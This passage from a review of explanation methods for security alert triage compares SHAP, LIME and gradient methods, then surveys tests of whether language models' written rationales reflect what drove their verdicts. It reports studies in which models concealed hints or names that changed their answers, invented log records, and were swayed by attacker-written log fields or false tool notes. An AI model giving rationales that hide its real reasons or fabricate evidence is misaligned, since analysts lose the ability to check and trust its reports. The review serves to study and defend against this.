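An attribution can be wrong about the model. Guo and colleagues used three tests to measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. First, they removed the features the explanation marked as important and checked whether the prediction changed. Second, they copied those features into an example of the opposite class and checked whether the prediction switched to the original class. Third, they kept only those features, filled in the rest at random, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. LEMNA did much better than LIME on these tests, both on malicious PDF files and on finding where functions begin in compiled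 code.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) reports a broader comparison with a different ranking. It applies six explanation methods to four neural networks: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA require only the ability to send inputs to a model and read its scores. The other three use the model's internal parameters. The gradient method measures how much the score moves when an input changes slightly, and Integrated Gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons in each layer.

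Their deletion test resembles Guo's first test. They removed the top-ranked features step by step and recorded how quickly the score for the original prediction fell. They also measured sparsity and stability. Sparsity is high when a method gives most features a weight near zero. Stability is the share of top features that reappear when the method explains the same input again. The table gives averages over the four networks.

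| Method | Needs model internals | Deletion test (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 s |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 s |
| LIME | No | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 s |
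| LEMNA | No | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | No | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |

LEMNA did worse than LIME in the deletion test on all four networks, including one for PDF files that Warnecke and colleagues modelled on Guo's own. The two teams used different settings for LEMNA, which may explain part of the disagreement, although Guo and colleagues report that their results don't depend much on the settings. The deletion test also has a weakness, because an input with its main features blanked out may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Still, a SOC that had chosen LEMNA because of its developers' tests would have had reason to test it again.

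Instability is a serious problem for evidence that somebody may need to defend later. With the three methods that only query the model, most of the top features changed between runs for the same alert and detector. The cause is random sampling, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies as a source of uncertainty in LIME. The Shapley value itself is not random, and a faster version of SHAP can calculate it exactly for models built from decision trees. The methods that use internal parameters gave identical results every time, but a SOC that rents its detector from a vendor usually has no access to those parameters.

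Benign verdicts were the hardest to explain. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of an input that change the prediction, and removing a few features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one of the Android detectors, only 31% of benign apps had a changed prediction in at least 5% of their altered copies. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that more than 65% of the whole dataset would get a degenerate explanation, and in one example SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero. In triage, these methods would therefore be weakest for alerts closed as benign, where a mistake is least likely to be noticed.

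Warnecke and colleagues also used the explanations to inspect the detectors, and found that all four relied on features unrelated to security. One Android detector treated a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet permission as signs of a harmless app, though malicious apps often have them too. An attribution that looks absurd may therefore accurately describe a flawed detector. An attacker may also have caused it, since other researchers have constructed inputs that change a model's explanation without changing its prediction. Those attacks need some access to the system, and Warnecke and colleagues found it hard to judge how well the attacks would work on security data.

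### What analysts made of feature weights

None of these tests involved analysts. In their 2022 study, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. Each participant saw an alert from the Suricata rule and a similar one from the neural network. They saw the network's alert without an explanation at first, and then with explanations from LIME and SHAP, each of which was a table of the three features with the largest weights.

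In the SHAP table, these were a protocol value meaning "no next header" (0.18), a packet lifetime of 254 (0.14) and a window size of zero (0.09). The heading gave the sum of the weights as 8.2. Shapley values for a score between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than 1, so the weights may have explained a raw output of the network before it was converted to that scale. An analyst would have been unlikely to work this out from the table.

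The participants found the rule's alert detailed and easy to understand. They thought the network's alert gave a better overview of the data, but not enough explanation or control for making a decision. They also expected it to require more knowledge. They saw no advantage in analysis time for either type. But one participant valued the weights for pointing to fields they "never would have thought of checking", and expected to work faster by starting with those.

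The trouble with the weights was partly vocabulary. Eriksson and Grov refer to a "semantic gap", a term from earlier work on intrusion detection for the difference between a data scientist's language and a security analyst's. A weight of 0.14 on packet lifetime describes the detector, but the analyst needs to know whether the source is the company's own scanner, what the target machine does, and whether the same thing happened last week. When asked what makes a good alert, participants wanted one they could act on that included its trigger, the affected systems and the history of similar alerts. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, found a similar preference for context among a larger group of practitioners.

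Many analysts in Eriksson and Grov's study wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME provide, although the researchers had expected them to want its details hidden. This is reasonable, because a feature's weight is hard to interpret without knowing what data the model was trained on and how often it is wrong. The study covered one SOC and one type of attack, and it recorded analysts' opinions without measuring whether the explanations improved their verdicts.

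Poinkar and Kazi did measure verdicts, and report far better results. In their study, 24 analysts from three organisations triaged 30 alerts under each of three conditions. The analysts took 47.3 seconds per alert with only the classifier's label, 15.4 seconds with the label and SHAP, and 8.2 seconds with SHAP and a counterfactual. Adding the counterfactual to SHAP also raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

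The paper omits too much for these figures to be reliable evidence. It doesn't give the order of the conditions, and if every analyst began with bare labels, practice alone would have made the later rounds faster. A third of the alerts were borderline, but the paper doesn't explain who decided the right answers for them. It also attributes higher classifier accuracy to the explanation modules in its results table, though explaining a finished prediction can't change it. And it says Warnecke's study tested a method called Anchors and found which explanations were preferred, but that study did neither. It is plausible that analysts work faster with counterfactuals, but a better study is needed to test this.

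### From computed weights to written reasons

A language model solves the vocabulary problem by writing its rationale in the words a colleague would use. For example, it can describe the FIN-BK-02 download as part of a nightly backup. It can also draw on context that was never one of a detector's input features, and it can write a rationale as easily for a closed alert as for an escalated one.

A SOC that replaces SHAP or LIME with a language model's written rationale loses the defined procedure that connects the explanation to the model. SHAP and LIME compute their weights by running the detector on altered inputs and recording how the score changes. The result may be unstable or hard to read, but another person with access to the detector can repeat the calculation, measure the error and compare methods, as Warnecke and colleagues did. A language model generates its rationale by the same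 process as its verdict, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

A SOC could apply the older approach to a language model by removing records from its input and asking for a new verdict each time. This would require many runs of the model, since Guo's and Warnecke's teams each used 500 altered copies to explain a single prediction with LIME. If the model also chooses its own searches, each removal may change the searches that follow, making it unclear which change affected the verdict.

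If the account's name had decided the FIN-BK-02 verdict, an attribution might have revealed it, but the attribution would have been a list of fragments that few analysts would read to the end.

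## Whether the rationale reflects what drove the verdict

A SOC can only find out by experiment whether a written rationale reflects what drove the verdict. The rationale for FIN-BK-02 cites a scheduled task and a change ticket, which implies that the verdict depended on both. A tester can change the facts and rerun the model. If a cited fact mattered, changing it should change the verdict in at least some of the reruns. Changing a fact that the rationale leaves out should make no difference. The rationale is faithful to the extent that it passes both checks.

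Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, calls an explanation unsound if it cites factors that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits factors that did. Incompleteness is usually worse in triage, because an analyst can't question a deciding factor that the explanation omits, whereas following up an irrelevant record takes only a few minutes.

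### How the tests work

The most direct test is to delete the evidence that the rationale cites. The tester removes a record, reruns the model several times and counts how many reruns end in a different verdict. This test needs two controls. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester also reruns the unaltered alert. Any deletion leaves the model with less information, so the tester should also delete a similar amount of uncited material. *TRIAGE* (2026), a system that predicts medical risks from patient records, shows the value of the second control. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased measurements that the rationale cited and, separately, the same number of measurements at random. Random erasure hardly changed the predictions. Erasing cited measurements changed them more and more, until agreement with the original predictions fell below chance.

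Deleting one piece of evidence at a time can miss a real cause when the evidence overlaps. If either E2 or E3 alone is enough for the model to close the alert, removing just one of them won't change the verdict. The tester should therefore remove them separately and then together.

A second test alters details that the rationale does not cite. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, wrote 3,000 short decision scenarios in ten fields, including lending and hiring. They swapped names, credentials or wording and kept the relevant facts fixed. To measure noise, they made 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, and the decision flipped in about 5% of them. Across 11 models, credential swaps flipped 5.8% of decisions and name swaps 2.2%, so the averages show little beyond noise. In finance, however, credential swaps flipped 22.6% of decisions. In one example,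 a model recommended buying a share when the figures came from a leading bank's analyst, but holding it when the same figures came from a retail investor's blog.

Basu and Chakraborty also used software to compare the rationales in 140 flipped pairs. In about 20% of them, the two rationales meant the same thing although the decisions differed. Someone who read only one rationale from such a pair would have seen no sign that a credential had affected the decision.

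In a third test, the tester plants a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a line stating that the answer is C. The tester finds the cases in which the model switches to that answer, then checks whether its explanation lists the cue as a reason. The tester knows what caused the switch, having planted the cue. The test detects omissions, but it doesn't show whether the reasons the model gave influenced its answer.

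In the fourth test, the tester cuts the reasoning trace short and makes the model answer at once. If the answer is the same after the first step as after the last, the later steps probably did not determine it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. The paper adds a complementary test, in which the tester inserts an error into the trace and checks whether the model's continuation follows it.

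Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, turn the fourth test into a measurement. They stop the trace at each step, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. The importance of a step is

A = P(same answer | trace including the step) − P(same answer | trace before the step)

In one geometry problem, two steps looked similar because each began by saying there might be a mistake. The first checked the problem's setup and left the probability unchanged. The second found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. However, a logically necessary step may still score zero if the model would have produced it, or something equivalent, in every continuation.

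### Testing the FIN-BK-02 rationale

Suppose a tester runs the model 20 times on each version of the invented alert. The model closes the unaltered alert in 19 runs and escalates it in 1. It also escalates the alert in 1 run when the tester removes the cited record E2, the scheduled task. When the tester changes the account's name from svc-backup to svc-report, the model escalates the alert in 14 runs, although the rationale never mentions the name.

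The rationale is incomplete because it omits the name, which decides most of the runs. If the name made no difference, a gap as wide as 14 to 1 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. The rationale also looks unsound, but the evidence for this is weaker. With only 20 runs, the true flip rate after removing E2 could be as high as 24%, and E3 may have made up for the missing record. The next step would be to remove E2 and E3 together.

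The tester has to change the name in every record. Otherwise the alert would concern svc-report while the scheduled task still ran under svc-backup, and this mismatch would be a good reason to escalate. A further version using svc-backup2 would show whether the verdict depends on the word "backup" or on any change of name.

The searches also have to stay the same, so the tester should give the model the saved results of the original investigation. This is easy in Elastic's design, because the final agent works only from a case file. If a model chooses its own searches, reusing saved results tests only its last decision and misses any influence the account's name may have had on what the model looked for.

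### What researchers have found in general models

The cue test has been used the longest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options to favour one answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that answer, and their explanations never mentioned the order. When the favoured answer was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

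In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to produce long traces before they answer. The researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and, when the model adopted it, checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives a figure below 20% for the same study, perhaps because the rate depended on the kind of hint. By either account, most traces omitted a factor that had changed the answer. Both models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a model that a SOC would buy today.

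Du and colleagues found in 2026 that a cue can also settle a model's answer before it starts writing out its reasoning. They gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 personal conflicts in which online readers strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. Agreement with the cue's answer rose from 37% to 95%. The share of reasoning traces with at least one step that shifted the answer by 10 percentage points or more fell from 58% to 15%.

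Readers can't easily tell which steps in a trace matter. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps in mathematical traces, and even on familiar kinds of problem the best model scored a ninth of the highest score the data allowed. Training a model for the task helped with wrong answers but much less with correct ones. The study used small models and mostly mathematics, so the size of the gap may differ for triage. The result is still a reason to distrust an analyst's or a second model's impression that a particular line in a trace was decisive.

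Models disclosed their use of planted evidence far more often than their use of planted hints. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers inserted one misleading article among the sources for each of 489 forecasting questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5%, and mentioned but resisted it on 14.7%. This count is generous because a mention in just one of three answers was enough. But even among individual answers that adopted the false evidence, only 3.8% failed to mention the article.

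The difference probably arises because a news article belongs in a forecaster's argument, while a leaked answer does not belong in a solution to a problem. If this carries over to triage, a forged change ticket that swayed the verdict would probably appear in the rationale, since analysts routinely cite tickets. The word "backup" in an account's name would be less likely to appear, even if it had swayed the verdict too.

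Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a close parallel in code. The model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function returns in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the function did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Their system finds such behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt, for about $1 to $2 per investigation.

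Asking the model whether a name mattered is not a good substitute for this kind of experiment. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers. They also trained each model, on the same kind of data, to predict changes in the other's answers. Each model predicted the other's changes as accurately as the other did. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its behaviour, although they note that another team found such evidence in a test with planted hints.

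*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that self-explanations still help an observer predict what a model will do in related cases, which is much of what a SOC wants from them. The paper also counts explanations so misleading that every observer model makes the wrong prediction. In its example, a model lets four men die rather than act and cause the deaths of four women. Its explanation is that the numbers are equal and that it follows a principle of not taking active measures, which sounds like a rule that would apply whoever was in danger.

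Developers have also tried to train models to report what influenced their answers. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which its trained model writes that it is matching a supplied answer, while models trained in other ways write a made-up calculation that leads to that answer. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the training works. Success with hints may not transfer to other cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A vendor's claim that its model reports planted hints would therefore be weak evidence that the model reports the influence of account names.

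### Few tests use security data

Researchers have run very few of these tests on security data. The test closest to triage is in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, by Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026). They used GPT-4o to label messages in Modbus, a protocol that controls industrial equipment, as normal or critical. Their software reduced each message to a few short codes for properties such as its direction, its function and the time since the last message. After the model labeled a message, they gave it the message and label in a second call, and it copied out the codes that supported the label.

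Removing the cited codes flipped 95% of the critical verdicts but only 44% of the normal ones. Keeping only the cited codes left the verdict unchanged in about 96% of cases. The cited codes were usually enough to reproduce a verdict, but the model didn't need them for most normal messages. This makes sense if a normal verdict rests on the absence of anything suspicious, because then no particular code determines it. This result also means that the explanations were least informative for the verdicts that would close an alert.

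The experiment had no control that removed random parts of the messages. Because the messages were so short, some flips may have come from damage to the message rather than from the loss of the cited evidence. When the model proposed a single edit that should flip the label, the edit worked only 23% of the time. A Modbus message is also far simpler than a SOC alert with a process history, a ticket and several searches.

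*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a workflow for handling money-laundering alerts that includes a similar test. The model gives a factor as the reason for its recommendation, and the software changes that factor slightly and runs the model again. The software accepts the factor only if the decision changes as expected and the rationale and citations change with it. A SOC could use the same test to find cited records that had no effect on the verdict, but it would miss the influence of the account's name, because it starts from the factors that the model has stated.

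Irrelevant context can also change security verdicts. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models identical source code and asked whether it was vulnerable, varying the wording of the task, an earlier verdict on the code, or the description of its author, such as a principal security engineer or a new junior developer. The verdicts of all eight models shifted. The average effect was 33.2% for wording, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the actual flaw, so the problem they stated can't have changed the verdict. Triage prompts contain similar context, including severity labels and notes that somebody closed a similar alert last week.

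### Which tool findings a model checks

A triage model also receives the conclusions of other tools, and it matters whether the model checks them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (October 2026) tested this on 916 pairs of functions in C or C++, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. An analysis program wrote notes on each function, such as which checks protect a memory access. Liu and Gao then gave models the same function with no notes, true notes or false notes.

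The false notes were of two kinds. False assurances, attached to vulnerable functions, said that the missing check was present. One placed the check on line 12, which held only a return statement. False alarms, attached to repaired functions, said that the check was missing or gave no protection. A careful reader of the function could refute either kind. The study covers 16,572 audits and 11 model configurations from four vendors. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations for the first four configurations.

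| Model | Vulnerable functions found, true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances led two of the four models to miss real flaws, although the drop in detection for deepseek-v4-pro rests on only 29 functions. False alarms did no harm, and with them two models cleared significantly more of the repaired functions. Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points over showing no notes.

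Accuracy can hide deference, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note pulls verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. A positive value means that false assurances have a larger effect than false alarms. The researchers recorded their prediction of a positive value before running seven more models, and the average was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Four of the seven found 13 to 19 percentage points fewer flaws when the code came with a false note that the check existed.

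The models' answers suggest why. During the audit, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually detect a false assurance, but it often didn't check for one during the audit. However, qwen-plus disputed assurances more often than alarms.

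Source code differs from log data because the model can see the whole function, while an investigator never sees the whole network. But triage involves many reassuring inputs, such as a reputation service's report that an address is clean, an asset database entry that lists a server as a backup host, and the statement in E3 that somebody planned the change. Tsegai and colleagues saw agents treat even an empty search as a reason to dismiss an attack alert. Liu and Gao's results suggest that a SOC should verify these reassuring inputs first.

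Liu and Gao did not test whether the answers were faithful. Many answers that followed a false assurance restated it as fact, with phrases such as "the static analysis notes confirm". Such an answer may faithfully describe a bad decision, and a reader can at least see which claim to check.

### Shorter reasoning in AIDR

If most steps in a trace don't affect the verdict, a system could keep only the ones that do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, present AIDR, a triage system that replaces a long trace with three to five bullet points. They argue that long traces are too slow for a SOC and that a label alone leaves nothing to audit.

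The shortening takes place while the developers prepare the training data. A general model writes 10 to 15 steps that explain an alert's classification. Software then scores each step r by

Rel(r) = ‖∇ log P(y | all steps)‖

where y is the alert's label. This applies the gradient method that researchers used on older detectors to the numbers that represent the step's words, so a high score marks a step to which the label's probability is sensitive. The software divides each score by the step's length and keeps the steps with the best ratio until it reaches a limit on the amount of text. If the shortened version predicts the label much less well than the full one, the software adds another step where the limit allows. The developers then train smaller models to write bullets of this kind, followed by a verdict.

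AIDR graded the risk of 94.2% of test alerts correctly and took 2.3 seconds per alert, compared with 90.1% and 3.9 seconds for a model trained to write long traces. The reported reduction in text is 68% in the abstract but 29% in the results table.

These figures show that the system is faster and more accurate, but they don't measure whether its bullets are more faithful. The scores come from the model that prepared the data, so a step that affected its output may have no effect on the model that later triages alerts. The scores also measure how well the steps predict the correct label, so when the deployed model makes a mistake, nothing in the selection ties its bullets to the cause. A short sentence that only states the conclusion could also score very well. The gradient is a rough guide to importance, and it did worse than Integrated Gradients in the deletion test by Warnecke and colleagues.

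One advantage of AIDR is that the deployed model writes its bullets before the verdict, so they can affect it. There are only a few bullets, so a tester could replace each one with its opposite and see whether the verdict changes to match. Zhao and colleagues report no such test, so whether AIDR's shorter reasoning is faithful remains an open question. They also write that short bullets improve analysts' confidence, but they don't describe a study of analysts.

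Training on polished explanations could even make it harder to see when a rationale doesn't reflect what drove the verdict. Khanna and colleagues train partly on rationales that a model wrote with access to the correct answer, and keep only those that read as independent analysis. This filter selects rationales for how they read, regardless of what produced the verdict.

### Whether checkable evidence is enough

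A SOC manager might reply that none of this matters if the evidence holds up. The argument has three premises:

1. A SOC needs correct verdicts, and the model's route to them is of no interest in itself.
2. If the cited records are genuine and sufficient, the verdict is very probably correct, whatever caused it.
3. Analysts or software can establish that the records are genuine and sufficient without relying on the rationale's account of the cause.

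Faithfulness therefore adds nothing once the evidence has passed its checks. Similarly, a mathematical proof is valid if each step follows, no matter how its author found the theorem. Hu and colleagues take a similar approach to source code. Their system makes a model record its reasoning in fixed fields, such as where the program releases a piece of memory, and checks those fields against the code and against each other. It doesn't test whether the recorded reasoning caused the verdict, but it still exposes many errors that a model reading ordinary prose misses.

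The argument is sound for a single alert with decisive evidence, such as a matching file hash on FIN-BK-02. The account's name decided the verdict, but this did not change the outcome that night.

The third premise is harder to defend for ordinary alerts. Triage evidence is rarely as conclusive as a proof, and its weight depends on how the model selected it. A model that has already classified activity as a backup because of a name can usually find a task and a ticket that fit. The reader sees two genuine records that support the verdict, but not the records that the model passed over. To judge whether the evidence is sufficient, the reader needs to know whether the model would have reported contrary evidence.

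The first premise doesn't account for future alerts. Suppose the model closes every download by an account with "backup" in its name, and analysts check the file's hash for 5% of the closed alerts. As long as the accounts belong to real backup jobs, every check succeeds, and the SOC trusts the model more. Then an intruder creates an account called svc-backup3. The model closes that alert too, and there is a 95% chance that nobody checks it. The earlier rationales were full of true statements about tasks and tickets, so the analysts had no reason to look at the name. An intervention test on any of the harmless alerts could have exposed the shortcut before an attacker used it.

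The manager can have software check the hash every time. That would stop this intruder, because the account's name would no longer be enough to close an alert. But the check would then determine the verdict, using facts supplied by the model. Basu and Chakraborty tested this kind of arrangement, in which the model only extracts facts and a fixed rule decides. It reduced how often irrelevant details flipped the verdict for seven of nine models, in one case from 5.5% to zero. For GPT-5.2 the rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently.

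The disagreement is therefore about how many alerts have a decisive check that software can run every time. A SOC can largely ignore faithfulness for alerts that have such a check. For the rest, the verdict comes from the model's judgement, and the SOC needs to know what that judgement depends on.

It is difficult to test whether a rationale reflects what drove the verdict when the tester has to guess which detail to change. Luo's method avoids the guessing by removing everything the explanation does not cite from the input and asking the model again. On FIN-BK-02, this would remove the account's name and every other uncited detail, and a change in the verdict would show that at least one of them had mattered. Luo uses the method to produce more faithful answers and reports improvements on two datasets. In triage, it would be safer to use it only as a test, because the uncited material might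 include the one record that points to an intruder. Without that record, the model could wrongly close the alert even if its rationale was faithful.

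## Fabricated and misquoted log evidence

A rationale can correctly name what drove the verdict and still be wrong about the logs. Suppose the model misreads the scheduled task's start time and closes the FIN-BK-02 alert because it concludes that the task explains the download. Removing the task from the input would change the verdict, so the rationale would pass a faithfulness test even though the task doesn't explain the download.

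Fabricated evidence is a cited record, field value or event that does not exist in the data. Other errors involve only genuine records, as when the model attributes a record to the wrong server or omits the one record that would have changed the verdict.

### Seven kinds of error

The table gives one variant of the FIN-BK-02 alert for each kind of error. In every variant, the download is part of an attack. The model escalates the alert in the wrong-label variant and closes it in the other six.

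| Error | In the rationale | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Record that does not exist | Record E4 shows the same download the night before | There is no E4, and the server had never made this download |
| Real record, wrong value | E2 shows a task that starts at 02:14 | E2 exists, but the task starts at 04:12 |
| Real record, wrong host | E2 shows a backup task on FIN-BK-02 | E2 comes from FIN-BK-01, and FIN-BK-02 has no such task |
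| Invented link | The task in E2 started the process in E1 | Both records are genuine, but a remote login session started the process |
| Wrong label | The activity is theft of data | The file came in, and no data left the server |
| Decisive record left out | E1, E2 and E3, all quoted correctly | Another record shows svc-backup logging in from an employee's laptop at 02:09 |
| Exact quotation of untrue content | A record describes the download as a backup update | The record contains those words, but the intruder wrote them |

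An invented record is usually the easiest kind of false log evidence to expose, because looking up its identifier returns nothing, and software can do the lookup automatically. A model generates identifiers the same way it generates any other text, so after E1, E2 and E3 it may cite "E4" even if the SIEM contains no such record.

A wrong value is harder to catch, because the cited record exists and looks right. The reader has to compare every timestamp, address and account name in the rationale with the matching field in the record. A record from the wrong server is even harder to spot if the organisation set up its backup servers as copies of one another. The task name and account would be the same on FIN-BK-01, and only the host field would show the mistake.

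A model that writes prose can easily invent links between events. When two events share an account and a minute, it may connect them with a word like "started" or "because", even if the log shows only that both happened. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models*, describe a method that uses GPT-4-turbo to connect names, addresses and phone numbers in seized data. The method links items partly by how close together they are in the text, assuming that nearby items are probably related. This is a reasonable way to find leads, but neighbouring lines in a log sorted by time often come from unrelated jobs. Yin and colleagues also class a match between an IP address and a time stamp as a causal relationship, although the match alone shows only that the address was active at that time.

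A model can also link real people and actions incorrectly. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a model-written summary in which a support engineer advised a user to change their credentials. According to the incident's ticket, a security analyst had recommended this to the support engineer.

Labels often come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that separates tactics (an attacker's goals) from techniques (the methods). A sample output in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* lists "Credential Access" as a technique, but it is a tactic that covers many techniques. The same output lists 127.0.0.1 as an indicator, meaning a trace that defenders can search for elsewhere. Every computer uses that address to refer to itself, so searching for it would match machines throughout the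 network. The log may well have contained the address, in which case the model copied it correctly but mislabelled it as an indicator.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar mistakes by models. In the first, a model gave the ATT&CK entry T1556.004 the name "Bypass User Account Control", which belongs to a method of getting around a Windows permission prompt. The entry concerns logins to network devices such as routers, so a responder who trusted the name would examine the wrong kind of machine. In the second, a model reported a commit ID, which identifies a saved change to source code, as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. Commit IDs commonly have the same format as SHA-1 file hashes, so the string looks normal. An analyst who searched the SIEM for a file with that hash would find none and might conclude that the malicious file was not present.

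Readers can't detect an omission by checking the quotations in a rationale. For the FIN-BK-02 alert, E1, E2 and E3 are all quoted accurately, but the rationale omits a remote login at 02:09 that would change most readers' view of the alert. The model may never have retrieved the login record, or it may have had the record in its input and left it out. Readers can tell which happened from the evidence trail, but not from the rationale.

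In the last kind of error, the rationale accurately quotes a log entry that is false. Some log fields contain text from outside the organisation, and the person who supplied it may have lied. Comparing the rationale with the log will not reveal this. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, false content in fields that an attacker controls led models to close attack alerts that they had otherwise kept open. Such an entry proves only that someone supplied the text, so the reader needs to know who could have written to the field. The time the operating system started a process is usually better evidence than a description that arrived with the process.

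### What Google's analysts found

Kramer's study is the closest of these to a working SOC. The researchers took 50 closed incidents that Google's own security team had investigated in 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each incident's full ticket without the final summary and had the model write one. The tickets included the investigators' running comments, some of which later findings may have contradicted.

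Fifteen of the study's 18 Google analysts took part in this comparison. They read each ticket and then two summaries marked A and B, one written by the model and one written by a colleague at the time. They chose the better summary and explained why. In 89 of the 211 comparisons (42%), the analysts found imprecise or invented details in the model's summary, and in 73 (35%) they found details missing from it. They preferred the human summary in 61% of the comparisons.

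Some of the inaccuracies were small, such as giving an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. Others would have changed a reader's view of the incident. One summary gave the impression that security software had blocked the malware before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second had failed. Another included a claim, found nowhere in the ticket, that the project's owner was working to improve security.

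The most relevant example for triage comes from a second experiment, in which analysts edited the model's drafts. One draft gave "no action was needed" as the reason for closing a ticket, but the reason in the investigator's closing note was a lack of supporting data. An auditor would draw very different conclusions from these, because the draft implies that somebody had established that the activity was harmless. Analysts reported correcting at least a few facts in 44 of the 75 drafts and none in 27, with no answer for the other four.

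Human summaries were far more accurate than the model's, which were much more likely to add things that were untrue. Analysts criticised the facts in human summaries in only 9 comparisons (4%), in one case because a colleague had described a whole cluster of machines as compromised when the attacker had reached only one. Human summaries had no such lead on completeness. Both people and the model left things out, and in 87 comparisons (41%) analysts credited the model's summary with relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

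These percentages count the faults that analysts mentioned when explaining a preference, so some errors may be missing. Each summary also appeared in about four comparisons, so one bad summary could be counted several times. The percentages apply to whole summaries, which can have a much higher error rate than individual statements. If a summary makes six statements and errors are independent, an error rate of about 9% per statement is enough to put an error in 42% of summaries. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so the 42% is a poor guide to current products.

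The incidents were real, but the researchers generated the summaries for the study rather than taking them from live use. Neither Kramer and colleagues nor the laboratory studies of triage document a case in which a working SOC closed an alert for a real attack because of a fabricated record. Such cases would be hard to find because a closed alert may not be reviewed again, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

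### Indicators and detection rules

Errors in short technical strings are easier to count than errors in prose. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built their benchmark from the daily work of a team that turns public articles about attacks into intelligence reports. Experts identified 1,565 ATT&CK labels in the articles and 1,310 indicators, such as file hashes, addresses and domain names. The researchers compared these lists with the output of GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models they had trained further on security data.

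Depending on the model, 69% to 88% of the reported indicators were correct, but only 18% to 35% of the ATT&CK labels were. The models found at most 23% of the labels that the experts had assigned. Some of the incorrect indicators, such as the commit ID, were genuine strings that the model had misidentified rather than invented.

A model can copy an indicator from the article, but it has to infer a label from a description of behaviour and choose it from hundreds of catalogue entries. Extra training on security data raised GPT-4o's precision on indicators from 82% to 88% but lowered it on labels from 28% to 24%. Two experts might also label the same behaviour differently, which would make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The models are also old, but copying an indicator is still easier than choosing a label.

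In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) measured how the input affects fabrication. They asked openly available models to write rules for Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, from a description of a network and the known vulnerabilities of its machines. In some runs they also supplied proof-of-concept exploits (sample programs that demonstrate a vulnerability). They counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address missing from the supplied context or its description referred to a vulnerability or exploit unrelated to that context.

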